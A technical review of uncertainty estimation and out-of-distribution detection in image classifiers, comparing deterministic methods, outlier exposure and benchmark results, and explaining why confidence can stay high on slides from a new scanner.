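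All three take little compute to use. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random units switched off, took 5.17 milliseconds per prediction with ten runs.

### Stronger constraints on rotated digits

The original papers mainly tested whether the uncertainty score could detect foreign images. Postels and colleagues tested whether the score is higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones as conditions change. Their AUROC is the probability that a random wrong prediction has a higher score than a random correct one. They call this property calibration, although it depends only on how the scores rank predictions, not on whether confidence matches accuracy.

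They also introduce a second measure, rAULC. It starts with the predictions in order, from the most to the least certain. If $A(u)$ is the accuracy of the most certain share $u$, $\bar{A}$ the overall accuracy and $A^*(u)$ the accuracy under a perfect ordering, then

$$\text{rAULC}=\frac{\int_0^1 \big(A(u)/\bar{A}-1\big)\,du}{\int_0^1 \big(A^*(u)/\bar{A}-1\big)\,du}.$$

A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. A negative value means the network tends to be more certain when it is wrong.

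If feature collapse makes the scores unreliable, a stronger constraint should improve them. To check this, the team trained small networks on upright handwritten digits with constraints of various strengths, then rotated the test digits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. The correlation between the strength setting and rAULC was −0.83 for DUQ, so a heavier gradient penalty went with a worse ranking of errors. The correlation was −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP.

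The signs of the correlations for DDU and SNGP are harder to interpret, because a smaller setting means a stronger constraint in both methods, and the table does not show whether the team reversed the scale. But the two methods use the same constraint and their correlations have opposite signs, so with or without a reversal, a stronger constraint went with better scores in one method and worse scores in the other.

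MIR showed the clearest benefit, with a correlation of 0.76, although it does not try to preserve distances. It trains the network to reconstruct the image from its features, so that the features retain more information, and then fits Gaussians to them as DDU does. Postels and colleagues suspect that the distance constraints fail because ordinary distance between pixel values means little for images. The test may also have been unfavourable to spectral normalisation, because the lower bound depends on residual connections, and the main text describes a plain network with three hidden layers and mentions no such connections.

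### Corrupted photographs and driving scenes

Postels and colleagues then tested larger networks under three kinds of shift. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. Cityscapes-C applies the same corruptions to photographs of city streets. Its task is *semantic segmentation*, in which the network assigns every pixel to a class.

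CARLA-C is the most realistic of the three, although its images come from a driving simulator. The team recorded 32 sequences of 500 frames in each of four simulated towns, with the sun overhead. For the test scenes, they gradually lowered the sun from overhead to 5 degrees below the horizon, or added rain in four steps. This is a changed-conditions shift because a road is still a road in dim light or rain.

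All figures are averages over five training runs. AUROC, given in per cent, measures how well the score separates wrong predictions from correct ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | Cityscapes-C AUROC | Cityscapes-C rAULC | CARLA-C AUROC | CARLA-C rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2 | 81.5 | 0.737 | 85.4 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6 | 84.6 | 0.785 | 84.3 | 0.730 |
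| Ensemble | 85.0 | 83.5 | 0.751 | 86.3 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 83.3 | 0.759 | 85.3 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 67.3 | 73.1 | 0.542 | 46.7 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 79.0 | 72.9 | 0.564 | 74.4 | 0.619 |
| DUQ | 77.3 | – | – | – | – |

DUQ has no segmentation results because its training did not converge. It also failed on CIFAR-100, where the averages for 100 class centres became too noisy.

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only deterministic method that consistently beats softmax entropy, a score that an ordinary network already provides. That holds for the artificial corruptions, including CIFAR-100-C, where SNGP's AUROC was 78.8% and softmax entropy's was 76.2%. But no method clearly beat softmax entropy on CARLA-C, the most realistic shift in the study. SNGP was marginally worse on both AUROC and rAULC, and even the ensemble gained only 0.9 points of AUROC and had a slightly lower rAULC.

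The methods that model feature density did much worse. DDU's AUROC of 46.7% on CARLA-C is below chance, meaning it tended to rate wrongly labelled pixels as slightly more familiar than correctly labelled ones. Its segmentation was nearly as accurate as the ordinary network's, so the fault lies in its uncertainty score.

This may understate how well DDU can perform. In the same study, a CIFAR-10 network with DDU detected images of house numbers as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 66.3%, compared with 97.9% in the original paper. The later study used a different network design, and its network was less accurate (88.4% against 96.0%). For segmentation, the team had to adapt DDU by fitting a separate mixture at each position in the image.

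DCU, another density method, is better evidence of a general problem, which is that a score can be excellent at recognising unfamiliar images and add almost nothing about which predictions are wrong. DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart and then fits a Gaussian to each class. It detected house numbers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.2%, but at separating wrong from correct predictions on CIFAR-10-C it reached 79.4%, barely above softmax entropy.

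Postels and colleagues explain that the density measures how common an input's features are but does not account for the prediction the network makes from them. The features also contain details that have no bearing on whether the label is right. SNGP computes its score from the prediction, which may be why it did better. Postels and colleagues advise against scores based only on feature distance or density when users need to know which predictions to trust.

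### Later versions

*A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (Tian, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) abandons distance preservation. It starts from the fact that a logit depends on the angle between the features and a class's weights, and on the length of the feature vector. The angles determine which class fits best, while a greater length makes the network more confident. Training on clean images increases the length for every image, so the length no longer reflects how difficult an image is.

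Their network splits the length into a constant and a part that varies with the image. After training, they reduce the constant using held-out familiar images, and reduce it further for any image whose variable part is small. They measure calibration in the strict sense, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, their network's gap was 6.7 percentage points. For comparison, they cite the SNGP paper's figures of 9.0 points for SNGP, 15.3 for an ordinary network and 18.3 for DUQ. By this measure too, SNGP was better calibrated than the ordinary network and DUQ was worse.

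Other researchers kept the distance scores and looked for better features. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, take them from an earlier layer of a network that someone has already trained. For each layer they compute

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T)},$$

the share of the features' total variance that lies within classes. If it is below 0.2, images of the same class have become nearly identical and the layer counts as collapsed. Among the remaining layers, they choose the one where assigning each image to the nearest class centre gives the highest accuracy. They then compress its features and fit a Gaussian process or a mixture of Gaussians.

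This method needs neither retraining nor residual layers. An older network design without residual layers performed as well as a residual network trained with spectral normalisation. Jimenez and Katzfuss claim to match or exceed earlier single-pass methods, but only for detecting foreign inputs and for uncertainty on familiar data. These results leave open the problem Postels and colleagues found with ranking errors after a shift.

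Feature density can also supply what evidential deep learning lacks, a reason for evidence to fall on unfamiliar inputs. PostNet, which Postels and colleagues included in their tests, sets the Dirichlet parameter for each class to

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\,P(z \mid c),$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$ and $P(z \mid c)$ is the density of the input's features for that class. Here the counts do depend on the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10-C, though, PostNet separated wrong from correct predictions with an AUROC of 78.4%, about the same as softmax entropy. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) combines an evidential classifier with spectral normalisation and the simpler Gaussian density used in DDU.

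### How a 2026 survey rates the family

In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call SNGP one of the strongest single-model methods and rate it medium to high for both detecting foreign inputs and calibration. They rate DUQ, DDU and a related method as a group, giving them high for detection and medium to high for calibration. They also note that the whole family, like other single networks, lacks the disagreement between members that an ensemble offers.

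The joint rating is too favorable to DUQ, which did worse than softmax entropy in a paper by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, the team that proposed DDU. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a later version of that paper as their main evidence for the rating, though they advise checking such ratings against independent benchmarks. They cite Postels and colleagues only for the warning that results depend on architecture and training choices. But Postels and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion, that the poor ranking of errors is inherent in scores based only on feature distance or density.

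## How the signal is measured and what benchmarks show

To test an uncertainty score, researchers usually train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and compute the score for that dataset's held-out test images. They then compute the score for images from datasets with other classes, such as house numbers or textures, and measure how well it separates the two groups. Every image from the other datasets counts as unfamiliar, so nobody has to label them one by one.

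Papers used to choose different datasets, which made their results hard to compare. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) fixed the datasets for training, tuning and testing, and ran about 40 methods on them. They also split the foreign datasets into a near and a far group. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects. The far group consists of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet has so many classes that similarity is hard to judge, so its near group consists of the datasets that were difficult for detectors.

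### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random foreign image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. For example, if three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two foreign ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the foreign image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 83%.

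FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It describes a single threshold, and its meaning depends on which group a paper calls positive. Hendrycks and colleagues call the foreign images positive. They set the threshold $t$ to catch 95% of them and count false alarms on familiar images. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and count the foreign images that pass with them. If $s$ is the uncertainty score, the two quantities are

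$$\text{false alarms} = P_{\text{in}}(s>t) \quad\text{where}\quad P_{\text{out}}(s>t)=0.95,$$

$$\text{missed outliers} = P_{\text{out}}(s\le t) \quad\text{where}\quad P_{\text{in}}(s\le t)=0.95.$$

Tables use "FPR95" for two error rates: the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of foreign ones, and the share of foreign images missed when the threshold lets 95% of familiar ones pass. Lower is better for both, but the same detector can have very different values. Suppose a detector scores 90 of 100 foreign images above every familiar image and the other 10 below every familiar image. To catch 95 foreign images, the threshold must drop below every familiar image's score, so the false alarm rate is 100%. With the threshold set to let 95% of familiar images pass, the detector misses only 10% of the foreign ones. The AUROC is 90% in either case.

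### The 2018 results

Hendrycks and colleagues compared softmax confidence before and after outlier exposure on eight tasks. The table gives averages over ten runs. False alarms are the percentage of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of foreign inputs for the image tasks and 90% for the three text tasks at the bottom.

| Task | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms, outlier exposure | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, outlier exposure |
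|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 42.4 | 4.9 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| TREC (types of question) | 43.5 | 0.8 | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| SST (film reviews) | 74.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 89.3 |

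Outlier exposure reduced false alarms on every task, usually by more than half. These results made the method popular, and they are still the best evidence that the training can work on outliers the network has never seen.

The averages make the method look somewhat better than it is. The foreign images for CIFAR-10 included two kinds of random noise and artificial blobs, and after outlier exposure the false alarm rate was below 1% on each of these, compared with 4.8% on house numbers and 12.2% on textures. Since the overall average is 9.5%, the average for the remaining datasets must be higher still.

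Each of these rates is also measured at its own threshold, chosen to catch 95% of that dataset, whereas a system in use has only one threshold. To catch 95% of every kind of foreign image, it would have to use the threshold for the most difficult kind and accept the resulting false alarms.

### How often an alarm is right

In use, the value of an alarm also depends on how rare foreign images are. If a share $\pi$ of all images is foreign, and the detector catches a share $c$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the familiar ones, then the share of alarms that are right is

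$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose hospital A's classifier has the same error rates as the CIFAR-10 classifier after outlier exposure, and it receives 1,000 images, of which 50 are foreign. It flags 95% of the foreign images, or about 48, and wrongly flags 9.5% of the 950 familiar ones, or about 90, so only about one alarm in three is correct. With the ordinary classifier's 34.9% false alarm rate, there would be about 332 false alarms, and about one alarm in eight would be correct.

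If only 10 of the 1,000 images were foreign, only about one in eleven alarms would be correct, even with the better classifier. If there were one foreign image for every five familiar ones, as in the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, two in three alarms would be correct. That ratio makes the detector look far more useful than it would be at a hospital that rarely receives a misfiled X-ray.

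### Outlier exposure on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a stricter test than the 2018 experiments, although in its first version some classes appeared in both the training outliers and the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this overlap turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. In version 1.5 they separated the classes, trained each CIFAR and ImageNet-200 network three times, and provided separate outlier images for tuning.

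The table shows AUROC for the ResNet-18 classifiers. LogitNorm, which needs no outlier set, keeps the length of the logit vector fixed during training to prevent overconfidence.

| Task and foreign images | Ordinary training, softmax confidence | LogitNorm | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0 | 92.3 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7 | 96.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3 | 78.5 | 88.3 |
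| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8 | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3 | 82.7 | 84.8 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1 | 93.0 | 89.0 |

Outlier exposure clearly performs best for near outliers on both CIFAR tasks. LogitNorm does as well or better for far outliers, and it doesn't need a second dataset. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure gains only 1.5 points over ordinary training for near outliers and loses about one point for far ones. It also lowers classification accuracy by about half a point on each task.

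Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data help mainly when the test outliers resemble those used in training. The lead on near outliers for CIFAR-100 supports this, because Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets, has the same source as the training outliers. Li and colleagues found the same dependence in a small experiment. They trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples for an extra class of foreign images. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, but the classifier could not reliably place hamsters and mice there, because they are more like porcupines than cups.

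Training on outliers does not guarantee a good result. Three other methods in the benchmark also train on outliers, and each did worse than outlier exposure in all six comparisons. For far outliers on ImageNet-200, all four methods did worse than softmax confidence from an ordinary network.

The official leaderboard went online with this version in June 2023, according to OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). A later comparison, in *RankOOD* by Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), adds newer methods. RankOOD is based on the observation that a classifier tends to rank the other classes in a typical order below the one it predicts. For a photograph of a cat, "dog" might usually come second and "truck" last. RankOOD trains the network to keep to this order and treats departures from it as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

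Averaged over the same three tasks, outlier exposure still has the highest AUROC for near outliers, at 89.3%, compared with 85.4% for RankOOD. For far outliers it reaches 88.8%, behind RankOOD at 89.7% and LogitNorm at 90.4%. RankOOD also beats outlier exposure for near outliers on ImageNet-200, by 85.3% to 84.8%. That lead is weak evidence because Denipitiyage and colleagues trained their ImageNet-200 network for 300 epochs, compared with 100 for Zhang and colleagues, and fitted the weights in the RankOOD score on validation data that included foreign images.

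Their paper also shows how easily the two versions of FPR95 get mixed up. Denipitiyage and colleagues define it as the rate of missed outliers, while Zhang and colleagues define it as the rate of false alarms. But the two papers report identical AUROCs for the older methods, so Denipitiyage and colleagues probably took their FPR95 figures for those methods from OpenOOD too, which would make them false alarm rates. Wan and colleagues list the same CIFAR figures for outlier exposure in their comparison with AOE, so the percentages they report as missed images may also be false alarm rates. The methods would still rank the same if every row uses the same version.

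### Strong pretrained models

All the OpenOOD results above come from small networks trained from scratch. Many developers now start from a large network pretrained on millions of images. Its features may separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones without outlier training, in which case outlier exposure would help less.

The evidence for this is indirect. Zhang and colleagues tested two pretrained models on the full 1,000-class ImageNet task. DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design in every detection test once they had trained a new output layer for it. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, was much better on far outliers but had mixed results on near ones. The benchmark includes no classifiers trained with outliers for this task, because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to assemble an outlier set that doesn't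 overlap with the test images.

Newer models do even better on the usual tests. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) combined eight pretrained ImageNet classifiers with 21 uncertainty scores that need no outlier training. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, their most accurate classifier, EVA02-L, missed 5.8% of the foreign images in OpenImage-O, one of OpenOOD's far datasets, and 16.9% of those in NINCO, one of its near datasets. These figures are optimistic because each uses whichever of the 21 scores worked best on that dataset, and a developer could not choose that score without examples of the foreign images.

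EVA02-L may also have been pretrained on labelled images from some of the classes that tests treat as "foreign". Before its final training on the 1,000 classes, it was trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of labelled images, and some test sets take their outliers from that collection. If so, pretraining provided some of the same training as an outlier set.

Neither team tested a strong pretrained model with and without outlier exposure, so we don't know how much the training would add. The gain may be small on tests where the pretrained models already miss few images. Li and colleagues argue that larger models alone will not solve the problem. They trained a linear classifier on the features of a very large DINOv2 model to separate ImageNet images from foreign ones, using labelled examples of both. Even with these labels, its AUROC stayed below 95%. They call the remaining error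 irreducible for any method that uses these features, though a more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot.

### Easy differences between datasets

A detector can also get an inflated score by relying only on differences in framing or file compression between the familiar and foreign datasets. *OpenOOD* (2022), which describes the benchmark's first version, says the far datasets differ obviously in style as well as in class. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular datasets because their resized images contained artifacts that made detection trivial.

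Taking the unfamiliar images from the same source as the familiar ones can reduce these differences. ImageNet-OOD does this with 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, and people checked that none of the images show any of the 1,000 known classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

Rozumnyi and colleagues searched ImageNet's validation set for images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. Other researchers had already relabelled all 50,000 images and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators compared each of these with similar known classes, using a reverse image search and a description from a language model. Of these images, 655 clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but was labelled "electric ray". Another 962 did show a known class, and 980 remained unclear.

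EVA02-L missed 65.0% of the 655 foreign images, almost four times its 16.9% miss rate on NINCO. In a set of 1,000 images that includes 50 foreign ones, the threshold used to measure missed outliers would falsely flag about 48 familiar images, regardless of which foreign images were included. About 8 of the 50 foreign images would pass as familiar at the NINCO miss rate, compared with about 33 at the 65.0% rate.

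AUROC alone would not have shown much of this. It was 84.2% on the new set and 83.3% on an older one, IN1k-OOD, where the same network missed only 48.2% of the foreign images. A network can therefore have similar AUROC on two datasets but miss very different shares of their foreign images at the threshold used in practice.

The new set doesn't represent everyday foreign images, because every image in it had already fooled the people who first labelled ImageNet, and more than half show a close relative of a known class, such as another breed or species. The result still shows how much performance depends on which foreign images researchers choose. The size of the set is a smaller concern, because 655 images give a margin of error under four points.

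With models that compare images with text, a developer can supply the names of possible outliers instead of pictures. The model flags an image if it matches these names better than those of the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the average miss rate of eight such models on the 655 images was 77.8% with no added names. It fell to 58.6% with about 19,600 names that a language model had suggested as close relatives of known classes. With the correct names of the foreign objects, it fell to 13.8%, so this approach also depends on anticipating which objects will appear.

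### Familiar objects in the foreign datasets

Benchmarks can also err in the opposite direction, when a supposedly foreign image shows a known class. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common foreign datasets for ImageNet and left out the unclear ones.

| Dataset | Images showing a known class | Use in OpenOOD v1.5 for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
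| Places | 59.5% | None |
| Species | 57.0% | None |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | Near |
| Textures | 25.6% | Far |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | Far |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | Far |

Some errors come from the class names. Places has a "hayfield" class, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other images, the known object is incidental, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky.

These errors penalise good classifiers. In one example, a strong network recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and reported high confidence. That confidence was justified because "pole" is a known class, but the test counted the image as a missed outlier. A weaker network failed to notice the pole, reported low confidence and got credit for detecting an outlier. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector seemed to miss contained known objects.

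On Species, removing the contaminated images lowered the miss rate by 25.6% for softmax confidence and by 33.2% for a score based on distance in feature space. The contaminated test had therefore understated the distance score's advantage.

The audit also casts doubt on some results in later papers. Li and colleagues report that uncertainty scores do no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, and use this as evidence that networks can be confident about foreign images. But Bitterwolf and colleagues note that this class often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of that confidence may be correct.

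The ImageNet-200 results for outlier exposure have a related problem. One of the near test sets is SSB-hard, and about two fifths of the SSB-hard images in the audit showed one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Many of those objects probably belong to the 800 classes in the network's outlier set. If so, the test favours outlier exposure, and even its small gain of 1.5 points is overstated.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a cleaner alternative, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They also made simple synthetic images to test for particular weaknesses, including images like those a faulty camera might produce. Many detectors failed to flag the synthetic images, especially some that did well on natural photographs. A detector that scores well on photographs of unfamiliar objects may therefore still miss a camera fault.

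### From a ranking to a threshold

A hospital can't choose a threshold from the AUROC alone, even when the AUROC is perfect. Suppose familiar photographs at hospital A score between 0.1 and 0.3 and foreign ones between 0.4 and 0.6. At hospital B, a new camera raises every score by 0.4. The AUROC is 100% at each hospital, but a threshold of 0.35, which separates the two groups perfectly at A, would flag every photograph at B.

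Both versions of FPR95 avoid this difficulty by setting the threshold on the test data. To measure false alarms, researchers use the foreign images to find the threshold that catches 95% of them, but a hospital doesn't have these images in advance. To measure missed outliers, they set the threshold using only familiar images, which hospital A can supply. But a threshold that accepts 95% of hospital A's photographs may accept a much larger or smaller share of hospital B's.

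Zhang and colleagues studied part of this problem with what they call full-spectrum detection. They added images of known classes in changed conditions to the familiar test data, including corrupted photographs and pictures in other styles, such as drawings. The detector must accept these images and still flag unseen classes. On the full ImageNet task, the AUROC of softmax confidence for near outliers fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods lost more than 10 points. None of these classifiers had trained on outliers, so the drop shows a weakness of ordinary networks and does not measure how well outlier exposure works.

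Zhang and colleagues count an alarm on a blurred photograph of a dog as a mistake, because a person would still see a dog. But the classifier labelled only 54.4% of the enlarged familiar set correctly, compared with 76.2% of the original set. Many alarms on the changed images would therefore have warned of wrong labels, which is what hospital B needs from its score, but the full-spectrum test counts them as errors.

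## Why the trained signal can stay silent on a new scanner

Outlier exposure trains a network to make uncertain predictions on one particular second dataset. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the output that minimizes the loss for any given input. Their result explains why a network can reliably flag street photographs and still make a confident prediction on a slide from a new scanner.

### The output that minimises the loss

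Suppose an image $x$ could turn up in either dataset. Let $p(i|x)$ be the probability that it came from the task data, where $i$ stands for in-distribution. If it did, its label is class $k$ with the ordinary class probability $p(k|x,i)$. If it came from the outlier set instead, the target is $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes. The average loss on this image is then

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\,p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i) + \frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}\Big]\log f_k(x),$$

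where $f_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. This is a cross-entropy with the expression in brackets as its target, and a cross-entropy is smallest when the output equals the target. The ideal output is therefore

$$f_k^*(x) = p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i) + \frac{1-p(i|x)}{K},$$

which is Theorem 2 in the paper. The ideal classifier mixes its ordinary prediction with a uniform one, and $p(i|x)$ sets the proportions.

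The paper that introduced SNGP derives the same mixture for a classifier that knows how familiar each input is. The difference lies in the mixing weight. In outlier exposure, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(i|x) = \frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|i) + \lambda\, p(x|o)},$$

where $p(x|i)$ and $p(x|o)$ are the densities of $x$ in the task data and the outlier set, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Only the ratio of the two densities matters. If an image becomes a million times rarer in both datasets, $p(i|x)$ stays the same.

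### Three inputs to a slide classifier

In this example, the classifier of tissue slides at hospital A has two classes. It uses web photographs as outliers and a penalty weight of 1, so both datasets count equally. If the ordinary class probability is 0.95 for every input, the confidence is $0.5 + 0.45\,p(i|x)$. The densities in the table are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Input | Density among slides | Density among web photographs | $p(i\mid x)$ | Confidence |
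|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar slide | 99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.946 |
| Street photograph | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| Slide from a new scanner | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.950 |

The slide from the new scanner is 99,000 times rarer than the familiar slide among hospital A's images, and a thousand times rarer still among web photographs. The ideal classifier is therefore slightly more confident about it than about the familiar slide. For the confidence to drop below 0.8, $p(i|x)$ would have to be less than two thirds, so the slide would have to be at least half as common among web photographs as among hospital A's slides. With the penalty weight of 0.5 that Hendrycks and colleagues used for images, it would have to be at least equally common.

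Other losses have the same problem when used with the same outlier set. The ideal classifier with an extra class gives "other" a probability of $1-p(i|x)$, which is 0.001 for the new slide and 0.01 for the familiar one. Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove that, in energy training, the ideal energy changes linearly with $p(i|x)$ from one margin to the other. With margins of −23 and −5, the energies are about −22.8 for the familiar slide, −5.2 for the street photograph and −23.0 for the new slide. A prior network trained with the reverse divergence averages its sharp and flat targets with the same weights, so its precision would also be high for the new slide.

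In this ideal case, high confidence would usually be harmless because the answer would usually be right. The correct labels stay the same when conditions change, and the ideal classifier has the true class probabilities. A real network has to estimate them for a kind of slide it has never seen. It can correctly identify the image as more like a slide than a web photograph but still misjudge whether the tissue contains a tumour. Even if only 70% of its answers on the new scanner's slides are correct, $p(i|x)$ does not lower the stated 95% confidence.

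### A detector that looks in one direction

A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues makes the geometry easier to see. They use it to argue that the best model of the familiar data isn't necessarily the best detector, but it also fits outlier exposure. Familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and outliers come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the densities is

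$$\frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|o)} = e^{2-2x}.$$

At 0 the ratio is about 7. At −4, where both kinds of input are very rare, it is about 22,000, so the ideal detector rates −4 as far more familiar than 0. This detector has an AUROC of 92% if the foreign inputs met in use are centred on 2, like the training outliers, but only 8% if they are centred on −2. A score that measures only the distance from 0 has an AUROC of 86% in both cases, so training on outliers gains six points in the first case and loses 78 in the second.

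Trained networks show a similar pattern with unseen classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network solely to tell CIFAR-10 images from a large set of varied photographs, the outlier set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the network accepted none of the held-out outlier photographs but 83.8% of CIFAR-100 images. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set instead, the network accepted 0.02% of the outlier photographs and 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than the 95% of familiar images it accepted. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images come from the same collection and have the same format, and they resemble each other much more than they resemble the outlier photographs. Combining this network with the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier lowered the acceptance rates for the unfamiliar CIFAR images to 60.0% and 81.2%, respectively.

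These tests changed the objects and kept the style, whereas a new scanner does the opposite. They support the account by showing that an image foreign to the task can still fall clearly on the task's side of the comparison.

The theorem only describes what the loss rewards with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that training can approach this ideal arbitrarily slowly and that networks have their own biases. A real network might therefore give uncertain predictions on the new slides, perhaps because their colours weaken the features it relies on, but outlier exposure doesn't train it to do so.

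### Noise as a measure of rarity

In theory, using uniform random noise as the outliers would make the signal respond to rarity. Every image is equally likely under such noise, so $p(x|o)$ is a constant and $p(i|x)$ falls as an input becomes rarer in the task data. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal detector trained with this noise ranks images exactly by their density in the task data. They doubt that this helps in practice, because a network can distinguish photographs from noise without learning much about other photographs.

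Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, tested this kind of training. They made outliers from random noise and from training images with shuffled pixels, then smoothed both to give the noise some larger structure. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the method lowered average confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 32.7%. For models trained on CIFAR-100, that confidence hardly changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%. A slide from a new scanner resembles the old slides much more than a house number resembles a photograph of a dog, so the CIFAR-100 result is probably the better guide to what would happen with a new scanner.

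### Where neither dataset has examples

If nothing like $x$ occurs in either dataset, the formula for $p(i|x)$ gives zero divided by zero. The output at $x$ doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't determine what it should be. This is the usual situation for a new scanner, because neither hospital A's archive nor a collection of web photographs contains slides from it. The densities in the table describe unlimited data. With real data, the network extrapolates from the images it has seen, and the result depends on its design and the features it learned.

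The uncertainty signal can fail even on inputs close to the outliers used in training. After training on noise, the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 10.0% on new noise images, the lowest possible with ten classes. The researchers then altered each image to make the network as confident as possible, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered images still looked like noise, but average confidence on them was 98.5%.

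Their remedy, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), runs a similar search during training and penalises high confidence on the worst image found. This lowered average confidence on altered noise to 11.2%. Confidence on CIFAR-100 images, another kind of unfamiliar input, stayed at 76.4%, the same as in the ordinary network.

### ReLU networks far from the data

A common kind of network is built from ReLUs, functions that replace negative numbers with zero, and the way it extrapolates to very distant inputs is mathematically predictable. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region, where the differences between the logits change at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows.

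If the gap between two logits in that last region is $0.1\,\alpha$, softmax confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 10$, 99.3% at 50 and 99.995% at 100. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence approaches 100% as $\alpha$ grows for almost every starting input. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in the region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. It holds for any training data, so no outlier set can make such a network uncertain everywhere.

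The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. They still found a related effect when they multiplied the pixel values of noise images until the network was 99.9% confident and then clipped them to the valid range.

| Training data | Median multiplier, ordinary training | Median multiplier, ACET | Over 95% confident after cutting back, ordinary training | Over 95% confident after cutting back, ACET |
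|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

ACET delayed the overconfidence on three of the four datasets but could not remove it, as the theorem predicts. It did much better within the valid input range, which shows that training can help when inputs are bounded.

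A new scanner changes many pixel values moderately but doesn't multiply any of them without limit. So although the theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible input, it doesn't explain why a network would be confident about slides from the new scanner.

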